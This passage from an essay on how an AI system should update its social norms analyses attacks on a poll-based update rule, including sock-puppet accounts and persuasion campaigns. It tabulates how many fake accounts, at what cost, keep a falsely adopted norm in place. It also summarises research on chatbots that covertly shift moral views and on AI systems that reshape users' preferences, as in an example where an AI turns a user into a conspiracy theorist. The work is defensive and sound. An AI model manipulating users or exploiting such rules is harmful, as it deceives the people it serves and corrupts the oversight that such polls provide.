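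People can also take slippery slopes seriously and still support the first step. Volokh (2005) examined the argument that recognising same-sex marriage would make legal recognition of polygamy more likely, and ended by explaining why he still supported same-sex marriage. The harm of a bad later step should be weighed against the benefits of the first one, and voters may be able to stop before they reach the later step.

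Steps can also improve a decision, because people learn from each one. If counting patients' own reports of drinking worked well, some people who had wanted to ignore drinking might decide that it should count. A new poll comparing the latest proposal with the original norm would then show majority support. In the earlier example, where nobody changed their mind, the same poll would still show 30%.

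## Can a change won by deception be locked in?

An attacker who gets a false majority past the example rule doesn't have to maintain it, and can withdraw the 751 sock puppets on the day the AI system adopts the new norm. Measured support then drops back to the genuine 45%, which was too low to adopt the change but is too high to undo it. The new norm stays, and no active sock puppets remain for anyone to find.

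### How hysteresis becomes a ratchet

Designers want hysteresis, a gap between the support needed to adopt a norm and the support needed to keep it, so that a norm doesn't flip back and forth as support drifts around 60%. But the rule treats a norm that honestly reached 60% and slipped to 45% the same as one whose real support never exceeded 45%. An attacker who gets a norm adopted by deception can therefore keep it in place with less support than adoption requires.

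The outcome also depends on when the developer discovers the sock puppets. If it finds them a month before the change, the count returns to zero, but if it finds them a month after, the rule as written leaves the new norm in place, because only 24 months with four groups below 40% can undo it. Exposure may then have little effect, as was the case for years on Croatian Wikipedia.

Now suppose opinion turns against the new norm, and honest support falls to 35% in every group. Without interference, the system would return to the old norm after 24 months. To prevent that, the attacker has to keep two groups at 40% or above, so that only three are below. In a group of n honest respondents, of whom a share p support the norm, x sock puppets that answer yes bring support to 40% when

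(np + x)/(n + x) = 0.40, which rearranges to x = n(0.40 − p)/0.60.

With p at 35%, x is n/12, which is 17 accounts in the group of 200 and 25 in the group of 300. The total is 42 accounts, compared with the 751 that won the change.

| Honest support in every group | Accounts needed to keep the norm |
|---|---|
| 40% or more | 0 |
| 35% | 42 |
| 30% | 84 |
| 20% | 167 |
| 10% | 250 |
| 0% | 334 |

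Even if every honest respondent rejected the norm, an attacker could keep it in place with fewer than half the accounts it took to win it. Those accounts would have to answer in only one month out of every 24 to keep breaking the run of months needed to reverse the norm. At $3 an account, 42 accounts would cost $126 every two years. If the developer had a 5% chance of catching them each time they answered, they would last 20 attempts on average, or 40 years.

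Chance can also keep a norm in place when opposition is only slightly above the required level. At 38% honest support, with a fresh random sample each month, at least two groups would reach 40% support by chance in about one month in four. At that rate, the clean-run formula gives an average wait of more than 200 years before the system would undo a norm that 62% of people opposed.

### When the AI system influences the people it follows

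These calculations assume that the AI system measures honest opinion without influencing it. If people also pick up views from the system, adopting a norm can change the results of later polls.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled this feedback. The three Google DeepMind researchers simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's estimate of them, and E for the environment, meaning the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. At each step, the assistant updates its estimate:

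M(t+1) = (1−λ)M(t) + λV(t).

This is the slow averaging discussed earlier, applied to one person, so M always lags behind that person's current values. The person's values change too:

V(t+1) = V(t) + w(E − V) + α(M − V) + the influence of neighbours + a small random change.

Here w is how quickly people learn from experience, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls them towards its estimate. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in the model it is the AI's influence over the user.

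If the environment moves at a steady speed, people end up (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind it. At the paper's default settings of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, that is 20 steps with no AI influence, 40 when α is 0.1 and 120 when α is 0.5. The assistant, however, stays 10 steps behind its user whatever the value of α. People in the model stop using an assistant whose estimate no longer fits them, but because this gap doesn't grow, the fit looks as good as ever and they keep using it while both fall further behind the environment. The paper calls this a "trust trap", and an assistant that flatters its user makes it harder to escape.

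The researchers also changed the environment suddenly and counted the steps until people's values fitted it nearly as well as before. Recovery took longer as α rose, and the delay grew sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In a 150-step run with an especially large shock, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new environment and kept using its assistants heavily.

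"Lock-in" is too strong a word for that result, because an appendix proves that in the basic model the effect of any single shock eventually fades. At the default settings, the slowest-fading part of the error halves every 14 steps without AI influence, every 32 steps when α is 0.1, and every 89 steps when α is 0.5. The second population was still recovering, but very slowly.

The pull becomes permanent in an extension of the model that adds C, a fixed set of values chosen by the developer. This is the closest the paper comes to an adopted norm. The assistant's estimate now moves towards both its user and C, which creates a steady pull on the user of strength a. Ignoring neighbours and random changes, the user's values settle at

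V* = (wE + aC)/(w + a).

This has the same form as the calculation for sock puppets, with w in place of the honest respondents and a in place of the fakes. For simplicity, we can treat the values as levels of support. If experience alone would lead 45% of people to support the new norm, E is 0.45, and if the AI system always favours it, C is 1. Support then reaches 60% when a is 0.375w. A norm adopted through fake support could then gain enough real support to pass the test without the fakes. If experience alone would lead only 35% to support it, a pull of w/12 would hold support at 40%.

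At the default settings with α = 0.1, an assistant would exert the larger pull if it gave the developer's values about a quarter as much weight as its user's. But nobody has measured these quantities in real people, and a step in the model doesn't correspond to any particular length of time.

The fixed pull also weakens the breadth requirement. Tomašev and colleagues consider two groups whose circumstances favour opposite values, +1 and −1, with the developer's values at 0. If a equals w and the groups have no contact, the distance between them halves. They have moved closer because they use the same AI system, but a rule that counts groups would treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

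Other extensions slow honest change further. If half of what people learn about the world reaches them through the assistant's estimate, their lag at α = 0.1 grows from 40 steps to 90. If institutions also adjust to public opinion as fast as people learn, society moves at half the pace that outside pressures would otherwise produce, even without AI influence. The pace falls to a third when α is 0.1 and a seventh when α is 0.5. The paper calls this "double stagnation".

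### Adaptive alignment and what the model leaves out

Tomašev and colleagues propose reducing α when a person's values are far from the environment and restoring it once those values have caught up. In a simulated shock, people with a fixed α of 0.8 stayed close to their old values, while those with an adaptive α moved to the new ones. When only α changed, the assistant's estimate was still near the old values, so it pulled people back when α recovered. Raising λ at the same time solved this by letting the estimate catch up.

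The method depends on knowing E, the values that would serve people best, which nobody can observe in practice. The paper says a developer would need substitute signals, but for a contested norm those might well be complaints, surveys or other feedback that the attacker can also fake. Raising λ is also risky, because a system that follows its users faster also follows fake users faster.

The model has no attacker. In it, everyone has an assistant, all assistants behave alike, and nobody is born or dies. Tomašev and colleagues also assume that the environment moves in the right direction, and they acknowledge that strong attachment to past values could protect people from a harmful shift, such as the erosion of human rights. This attachment would help against a deceptive campaign until the campaign succeeded, but the system would then become attached to the values the campaign had installed.

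### A belief that returns as evidence

People may also mistake the AI's agreement for independent evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025), which shares a lead author with *ProgressGym*, models this problem with a group of people and one AI trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person repeatedly takes noisy measurements and reports an overall estimate to the AI, which combines the reports and broadcasts the result. People treat the broadcast as new evidence, although it contains what they told the AI earlier. They therefore count their own views twice and pass the error back to the AI in their next reports.

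Let N be the number of participants, including the AI. Let τ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's stated confidence, and τ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. Then:

- if (N − 1)τ₁τ₂ ≤ 1, everyone's estimate converges on the truth;
- if (N − 1)τ₁τ₂ > 1, the chance of converging on the truth is zero.

Above the threshold, each pass through the loop multiplies the existing confidence, while new measurements add only a little more. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 in each direction are enough to cross the threshold. In simulations with the product at 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false value.

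The theorem doesn't establish how far from the truth the group ends up. If the early reports are honest and numerous, their average may be quite accurate, and becoming too sure of it would do limited harm. The danger is greater if someone has manipulated them, since the earliest reports end up with the most weight. The condition also doesn't hold automatically for huge populations because, according to the paper, people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. Fact-checking and other independent information also work against lock-in.

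Qiu, He and colleagues then replaced the numbers with written opinions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from r/changemyview and included whether population decline is good for future generations. Opinions on all four converged near one end of the scale. But real people differ more than these agents, which were copies of one model with instructions about how far to trust the authority. Real people can also check things for themselves, while the agents received no new evidence from outside the loop.

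To get evidence from real users, the researchers analysed 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT chats held through another website. The conversations involved 167,062 people over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, picked out the 2.5% most closely connected to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied those were. If there is a feedback loop, this variety should fall over time, especially after an update trained on newer human data.

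On the main measure, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at all three model updates the researchers could test, though the results for one of them were less consistent on other measures. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates of the updates' effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

That is weak evidence of lock-in, and the paper calls it preliminary. A narrower range of concepts doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, let alone that they adopted the model's view. People may also have asked a new version about different things because it was better at some tasks than others. Qiu, He and colleagues recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run.

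### Support that arrives after the change

The feedback only has to add 15 points to honest support of 45%. It doesn't have to make the belief unshakeable. In experiments, conversations with chatbots have changed people's opinions, so a widely used system could conceivably have an effect that large, although no one has tested this for an adopted norm.

In the kidney example, staff who see a history of drinking counted in every ranking may come to regard this as normal. Patients who ask why they rank low get an explanation based on the new norm, and new doctors have never known another system. Five years later, an honest poll might find 62% support in all five groups, and the support might last. A reviewer of that poll would find real people answering sincerely and no sign of the original fraud.

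This norm differs from an honest reform mainly in that its majority appeared only after the system adopted it. A developer who kept the old records and could identify the false answers would see that real support was 45% at the time of adoption. Later approval can't show that the original decision was sound, since the decision may have caused that approval.

### Two weeks to change a Community Note

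Community Notes decisions also become hard to undo, but only after a period of open dispute. According to X's guide, quoted by a contributor in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), notes can appear and disappear as ratings come in, until X locks their status after two weeks.

Many notes don't last that long. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that 13,202 (30.2%) of the 43,782 notes X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later lost their "Helpful" status. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics, and from posts by verified users or people with many followers. An earlier paper that collected the data, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), found that 70.0% of displayed notes kept their status and called this "highly stable". The two papers disagree about whether this loss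 rate is high.

Many reversals happen quickly. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) tracked 6,757 posts and found that 79.4% had a helpful note throughout the 48 hours after one first appeared. Notes that lost their helpful status in that time did so after a median of 15.5 hours.

Displaying a note exposes it to a larger and less friendly audience. According to *Consensus Stability*, the number of ratings jumped 39% as soon as X displayed a note, and 90% for notes that later disappeared. In the eight hours around display, people whose past ratings opposed the note author's supplied only 7.9% of ratings. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without those people's later ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. The data can't show whether these raters were sincere, partisan or working together.

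A false note therefore has to withstand real opposition before its status is locked. A false norm under the example rule faces no comparable test, because from the first day honest support of 45% is enough to keep it. A mistaken lock on a note also does limited harm, since most people have stopped reading the post after two weeks, whereas an adopted norm continues to affect every new user.

X has since made it harder for a note to appear. Under a change it documented in March 2025, every qualifying note waits another 30 minutes before display, and the wait can last three hours if a model predicts that the note will later lose its status. This duration requirement also affects good notes, since X allows the model to delay up to 60% of those that would have kept their status. The 30.2% figure predates this change, so the share of displayed notes that disappear may now be lower.

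### Entrenchment and sunset clauses

Lawmakers have long had to choose between stable rules and correctable ones. *Entrenchment* makes a law harder to change than an ordinary one. When the United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919, three quarters of the states had to approve. Repeal in 1933 required the same share, so any 13 of the 48 states could have blocked it. Repeal succeeded because opinion had moved a long way in 14 years. Germany's constitution goes further and forbids amendments that abandon certain basic principles, including respect for human dignity.

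The example rule resembles the American arrangement. Adopting a norm takes at least 60% support in four of five groups, and undoing it takes more than 60% opposition in four of five. Such a test can be reasonable when the original majority was real, but if it was fake, the true majority needs a supermajority to undo a norm it never agreed to.

A *sunset clause* works the other way, by ending a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The 1994 US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Lawmakers can also make temporary powers permanent instead of letting them expire. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act had expiry dates, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

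If new norms expired after four years unless they passed the adoption test again, the attacker would need the 751 fake accounts a second time. At a 5% monthly risk of takedown, that would cost an average of about $109,000 more in phone numbers. But if the AI system had meanwhile raised real support above 60%, the norm would pass again without any fake accounts. An honest reform would also have to pass again, and 85 fake accounts could block one with 70% support.

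### Easy reversal helps attackers too

That last problem is the main argument for keeping changes hard to undo. A process that lets honest people quickly reverse a bad norm also lets an attacker quickly reverse a good one. Community Notes has faced organised attempts of this kind. In Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes*, Tow Center researchers describe a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a displayed note "Not Helpful". The note lost its status about a day later, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this. The researchers found at least 20 other cases in which that channel or another urged subscribers to rate notes.

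The next table shows the trade-off using the thresholds in the example. It compares an attacker defending a false change that has 45% honest support with one trying to undo an honest change that has 70%. The system still undoes a norm only when four groups stay below the lower threshold for 24 months.

| Lower threshold | Accounts needed to keep the false change | Accounts needed to undo the honest change |
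|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 1,504 |
| 50% | 50 | 804 |
| 55% | 112 | 547 |
| 60% (no gap) | 188 | 336 |

Removing the gap entirely would make the attacker use 188 accounts to keep the false change, but each would have to answer only once every 24 months, for a total of $564. It would also cut the number of accounts needed to undo the honest change by more than three quarters. Those accounts would have to answer every month, so the phone bill over 24 months would fall from about $108,000 to $24,000. On these figures, closing the gap would do more harm than good, since it would barely hinder someone defending a false change and would make honest reforms much less secure.

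A stricter rule could undo a norm after 24 consecutive months in which fewer than four groups reached 60%. The campaign would then need all 751 accounts in at least one month of every 24 to keep the false change. But 85 accounts answering every month could undo the honest change.

The thresholds would matter less if the developer could cancel a change by proving that its original support was fake, without waiting for opinion to fall below 40%. The developer would have to show that the change would have failed without the false answers. If it only had to show that some answers were false, opponents could get an honest reform cancelled by planting fake supporters.

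## If a campaign really changes minds, has the rule been beaten?

Sock puppets leave false answers in the record, even if they are hard to find, but an attacker who persuades people leaves none. Suppose a company's three-year campaign raises sincere support for a change from 45% to 62% in all five groups, and the AI system adopts the change.

### Two causes, one record

The example rule uses only each group's monthly level of support. Let F be the function that turns this record into a decision. Suppose a campaign produced the record s, and people's own experience and argument produced the record s′. If s = s′, then F(s) = F(s′) for any F. Raising the threshold to 70%, requiring all five groups or waiting ten years would change F, but the two histories would still lead to the same decision.

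Statisticians call this an identification problem. Unlike polling error, it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Even a perfect poll of everyone on Earth would show only that support had risen, not why.

In practice, a campaign might leave a slightly different record from ordinary opinion change. For instance, a campaign could raise support in every group in the same month, while ordinary opinion often spreads from one group to another. By Bayes' rule, the developer should multiply its odds that a campaign was responsible by P(record | campaign)/P(record | no campaign). But an attacker who controls the pace can start in one region and let the others follow, which pushes that ratio towards 1.

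Knowing what caused a change in opinion also would not settle how an AI system should respond to it. Organised campaigners brought about much of the change in British opinion on slavery, so that change was induced, yet few people would want an AI system to have ignored it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, found a similar difficulty in a formal model of an AI system that serves one person and can also change what that person wants. The same mathematics can fit both a story in which the AI's influence seems sinister and one in which it seems welcome. They conclude that the formal structure alone may sometimes not be enough to identify the right objective.

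### How long do changed minds stay changed?

A campaign of real persuasion threatens a two-year rule only if its effects last or the attacker can keep renewing them. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment on moral judgements, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, and asked each to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performed badly.

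After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to lower a rating above 5 or raise one below 5, and it was instructed not to reveal this aim. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the person preferred dogs or cats. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

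| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None, neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

These effects are large by the usual standards, which count a Cohen's d (a difference divided by the spread of the scores) of 0.8 as large. For leniency, d was about 1.0 at two weeks. For strictness, the paper gives 2.07 in the abstract and 2.27 in the results.

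The immediate effect is more convincing than the lasting one. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift using acts that people had rated similarly but had not discussed, and those ratings hardly moved in the first five minutes. But by the two-week follow-up, ratings of undiscussed acts that had started above 5 had also fallen, so some of the apparent leniency may be drift. According to the abstract, the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings just after the chat and two weeks later did not differ significantly.

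The neutral chats are also a weak comparison, because they never covered the act. Five minutes of balanced discussion of the act might also have moved people towards the middle. Views on how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed much less consistently than views on the act itself.

Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people did not notice the influence, but someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the chatbot.

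In an earlier and much larger study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three exchanges lasting about eight minutes, while a control group discussed something else. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. On a 0-to-100 scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another.

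Two studies measured British adults' opinions on political issues, also on a scale from 0 to 100. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) followed up people whom GPT-4o had tried to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, and followed up participants after five to ten months.

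| Study | Follow-up | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues, moral judgements | Two weeks | All of it, before allowing for drift |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), political issues | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Costello and colleagues (2024), conspiracy theories | Two months | Nearly all of it |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), political issues, AI | Five to ten months | 14% (12.9 points fell to 1.9) |
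| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), political issues, humans | Five to ten months | 5% (7.3 points fell to 0.4) |

The human persuaders' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this last follow-up, though the AI's advantage remained when they checked for uneven dropout.

Conspiracy theories may be unusual because they depend on factual claims, and someone who has seen a claim refuted may keep rejecting it. Whether past drinking should count against a kidney patient is more like a political issue, where people keep meeting arguments on the other side. So the 14% is probably the better guide for a norm. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) also describes the shift in people's value priorities after talking to language models as temporary.

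Even ten months is less than half of the example's 24-month wait, and two weeks is about 2% of it. No experiment has shown that a conversation with an AI changes a moral view for years. History is better evidence that induced changes in moral views can last that long.

### Keeping people persuaded

In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI. If an attacker achieved this with everyone who opposed the change in the example, support would jump from 45% to about 71%. If 14% of that gain lasted, support would be about 49% some months later, and the count of months would have reset to zero. This estimate ignores people who would have switched anyway, but it suggests that a duration requirement is a good defence against a single wave of persuasion.

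A patient attacker could keep talking to the same people. If each conversation shifts someone's attitude by b points and a share r of the total shift survives until the next one, the shift remaining just before each new conversation settles at b·r/(1−r). If b is 10 and r is 0.4, roughly the share that survives a month, monthly conversations would hold attitudes at least 6.7 points above where they began. Weekly conversations, with the same rate of fading, would hold them about 42 points higher. The weekly figure is surely too high, since people can't become more and more persuaded of the same thing, but the comparison shows why frequency might matter more than the skill of any one argument.

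The fading also seems to slow down. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, only 1% would remain after five months, but the 2026 study found far more than that. Nobody knows how far the effects of repeated conversations add up. *Talk2AI* (2026) has begun to collect the data needed to find out, with more than 30,000 turns of conversation in which people discussed the same topic with a model over four weeks.

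An attacker who had to keep persuading people to maintain their support could stop as soon as the system adopted the change. If support then fell to 49%, hysteresis would keep the new norm in place, as it does after an attacker withdraws sock puppets.

Agreement that fades quickly may also have little effect on what people do while it lasts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on behaviour. Giving people information was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to change their behaviour, such as whether they signed a petition. The example rule counts what people tell a pollster, so it gives full weight to agreement that may not affect behaviour.

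### What would make a campaign legitimate?

If the support record can't separate good influence from bad, perhaps facts about the campaign can. Suppose a company that sells alcohol-monitoring tests wants kidney rankings to count past drinking. It campaigns under its own name, makes only claims it can prove, and pays for a chatbot that will discuss the subject with anyone for as long as they like. If this campaign fails a test of good influence, the same test ought to rate the movements against slavery and for women's votes more favourably, even though they were also organised, long and strategic.

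The company easily passes a test of openness about who is speaking, but the abolitionists did not always pass it. Elizabeth Heyrick published her 1824 pamphlet calling for immediate abolition anonymously. In 1806, British abolitionists backed a bill that stopped British traders from supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies, presenting it as a war measure against France and playing down its larger purpose. But hiding a name is different from inventing supporters. Openness also does little to weaken a campaign, since the participants in the conspiracy study changed their minds even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

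**No deception.** Thomas Clarkson collected sailors' testimony about the slave trade, and abolitionists circulated a diagram of people packed into the hold of the slave ship *Brookes*. This evidence was powerful and accurate in its essentials. But a good cause can also win support with bad arguments, as when some white American suffragists told Southern audiences that women's votes would strengthen white supremacy.

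A ban on falsehoods would exclude some dangerous campaigns. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, showed that a language model can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced this effect. We can't expect audiences to enforce the ban. In the 2026 debating experiments, people's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. The company would still comply with the ban even if it misled people by choosing which true facts to mention.

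**Responsiveness to reasons.** People who hold a view because of reasons should reconsider it when those reasons fail. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments, which is encouraging evidence that people do this. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and that the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Each claim may have added to the effect, or a longer list may have been more likely to include the claim that mattered to the listener. People may also have taken the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, which would not be a response to the reasons themselves.

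The historical movements did not rely on argument alone. Abolitionists organised sugar boycotts and sold medallions showing a kneeling man in chains, and militant suffragettes broke windows and set fire to buildings. The company's patient chatbot would do better than either movement on a test of how far a campaign relied on argument.

One test is whether people endorse the change on reflection. Most people now endorse abolition and women's suffrage on reflection, but they grew up after both had won. For individual conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts a changed view as genuine moral learning if the person thinks over the AI's perspective and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. That seems right for many cases, but a very successful manipulator would produce the same feeling, and before the conversation the person might have been appalled by the view they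 now hold.

**Whether support survives once the campaign stops** is the only one of the five tests that a poll can measure. It would catch a campaign whose effects faded like those in the political experiments, if the developer knew when the campaign had ended and had not yet adopted the norm. After adoption, the AI system's own influence might keep support up. Honest reformers would also find the test hard to pass, because their opponents can keep campaigning after they stop. The planters and merchants who profited from slavery, for example, lobbied against abolition for decades.

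The company does at least as well as the movements on the first four tests, and the fifth depends on how well its arguments last. Many people are uneasy about it, probably because nobody pays for a chatbot on the other side. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. The advantage came from volume, which an attacker can buy. It may therefore be better to test whether opponents had a fair chance to be heard than to judge the campaigners' motives or honesty. This test also helps explain why abolition seems different, since its opponents had plenty of money and seats in Parliament.

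### Does it matter where a view came from?

One answer is that a sincere view counts whatever caused it. Election officials, for example, count a vote whether the voter was persuaded by a book, a parent or an advertisement. Everyone's moral views have causes they did not choose, and a developer who discounted some views because of their causes would be deciding whose minds to respect. Leibo and colleagues give this position some support. They distrust attempts to find the values that everyone's better self would endorse, and argue that societies hold together despite deep disagreement because people share ways of resolving conflicts. On that view, a norm update rule works if the losing side can accept its procedure, and so the company has won fairly.

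Philosophers who study manipulation and autonomy disagree. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a preference is a person's own only if they did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it. The preferences of some participants in Hong Kong might fail that test, because the chatbot hid its aim from them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examined *adaptive preferences*, which people form by scaling down their wishes to fit what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People who have long gone without a right may tell a poll that they don't want it, and taking their answers at face value would then help to keep them without it.

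A strict test of origins would reject too much. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that what matters is whether the person endorses them. People who adjust their ambitions after an injury, for example, have not necessarily deceived themselves.

Origins also matter if the developer uses public support as evidence that a change is an improvement. Suppose each of n respondents gives a noisy judgement of this, and any two respondents' errors have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as reliable as that of

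n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 3,000 respondents and no correlation, that is 3,000 people. With a correlation of just 0.05, it is about 20. A campaign that gives everyone the same arguments, in every group, could easily create such a correlation without a single insincere answer. So could a popular newspaper, a shared religion or an AI system that everyone uses, which means that even organic agreement may be weaker evidence than the size of the majority suggests.

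A third position judges the change by its moral quality. Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), treats ethics as a technology that people developed to repair failures of altruism, and a change counts as progress if it helps ethics do that job better. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), give a central place to extending moral concern to people once treated as outsiders. On this view, if abolition was progress, the misleading presentation of the 1806 bill doesn't alter that, and a campaign to bring back slavery would be wrong even if it were open and honest.

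This is probably how most people judge the past, but it is hard to build into a rule. A developer who could reliably recognise moral progress would not need to poll five groups for two years. Also, someone who is wrong about a norm will mistake its correction for moral decline.

Process also matters in the theories of progress. In later work, Kitcher asks what everyone affected would agree to in a well-informed conversation where they took one another's perspectives seriously. Buchanan and Powell argue that moral concern tends to widen when people feel secure and to narrow when they see outsiders as a threat, for example as carriers of disease. Their account gives a developer a reason to look at how a campaign persuades people, because a campaign that spread such fears could reverse progress even if every change of mind were sincere.

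### Eight ways to follow preferences that can be influenced

Carroll and colleagues tried to settle the matter formally. In their model, a person's preferences at each moment determine how good an outcome is, and the AI's actions can change those preferences. They compared eight rules for deciding which preferences the AI should serve:

| Preferences that count | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
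| Those held at the end | The AI may change people in any way they later approve of |
| Those held at the start | People can't outgrow their old views, and the AI may still change them as a side effect |
| Those people would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that course, and harmful influence remains possible |
| Those held at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
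| Those held now, ignoring the future | The AI is less capable and may still influence people, as clickbait does |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to hold, none of which may prefer inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

One example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a believer. The first exposure counts as −100, because Bob still dislikes it, and each later one counts as +100, so the total is positive by the third. An AI that serves Bob's preferences at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead. If Bob is already a believer, an AI that serves his starting preferences will keep him one.

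Here the AI itself does the influencing, not an outside company as in the kidney example, but the developer faces the same choice about which preferences count. The example rule follows people's current opinions once they have lasted, so it rewards anyone who can change those opinions and keep them changed.

The fourth option is to ignore the company's campaign by following the opinions people would have held without it. Nobody can observe those opinions. And if the British would have kept tolerating slavery without the abolitionists, an AI system following this principle would have kept tolerating it too.

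The last option protects people from being changed in ways they would have rejected, but it also lets their earlier views block any later change. A slave owner who later came to see slavery as wrong would have blocked abolition in advance. Carroll and colleagues see a choice between this kind of caution, which favours inaction, and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic that such judgements are possible, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should take priority. For a norm update rule, inaction means keeping the existing norm even if it is wrong.

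## Which defences hold against a patient attacker, and what do they cost honest reformers?

A developer cannot tell from any poll why a sincere majority changed its mind, but it can make a majority much harder to fake and stop a fake one from lasting. Some defences fail if the attacker waits, and others exclude or delay the honest people whose support the developer wants to measure.

### Inviting people at random

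The developer could replace the open panels with a list of eligible people a hundred times as large and invite a random 1% of each group each month, much as X's filter does with ratings. The attacker would then need about 75,100 accounts instead of 751 to expect the same share of the answers. At $3 a month each, the phone bill over 24 months would rise from about $54,000 to about $5.4 million.

Even 75,100 accounts may not be enough. With that number, support in the four groups averages exactly 60%, so chance alone would push each group below the threshold in about half of all months. To have an even chance of meeting the threshold for 24 months in a row, the attacker would need about 114,000 accounts and $8.2 million.

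Waiting gives the attacker time to fill the list with fake accounts, though it doesn't raise an account's chance of an invitation next month. If 27% of the list is fake, a random sample will be about 27% fake on average, however carefully the developer draws it. The $5.4 million figure also depends on every account needing a working phone number every month. If the developer checks numbers only when people join the list, 75,100 American accounts would cost between about $20,000 and $93,000 in total. If only one honest person in five accepts an invitation while every fake does, about 15,000 accounts would be enough.

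Sampling works best with a list that is hard to join, such as an electoral register, but the developer of an AI system with users worldwide has no such list.

The developer should also invite new people each month. Over two years, an attacker could identify the members of a fixed panel and pay or persuade them.

Sampling excludes nobody on the list, though a movement can no longer send its own members to the poll. Chance is a bigger obstacle for reformers. With fresh monthly samples as small as the example's panels, a reform with 62% real support in every group would still have two groups below 60% in about one month in five. The clean-run formula then gives an average wait of roughly 70 years. Samples ten times as large would reduce it to just over 24 months, so a developer who adopts sampling also needs to pay for large samples.

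### Proving that each account is one person

A sound list needs a way to stop one person from joining it many times. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing who. An issuer, such as a tax office, gives each eligible person at most one credential, after a check that includes an offline step, such as an in-person appointment. When the holder joins a poll, their phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

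The poll receives only a pseudonym for each person. The pseudonym stays the same whenever that person uses the poll, so the developer can refuse a second registration, but it is different on every other service. Even if the issuer and the services pool their records, they can't link a person's pseudonyms.

Patience and cheap language models help much less against this defence, because software can't attend the appointment or forge the proof. Bans also last, so after a takedown the attacker needs 751 other people, not just new phone numbers. At a 5% monthly risk of takedown, a campaign would need about 2,600 people on average to complete 24 straight months without a takedown. The protection is weaker if the poll accepts several issuers, because each applies its own limit and someone with credentials from five could join five times.

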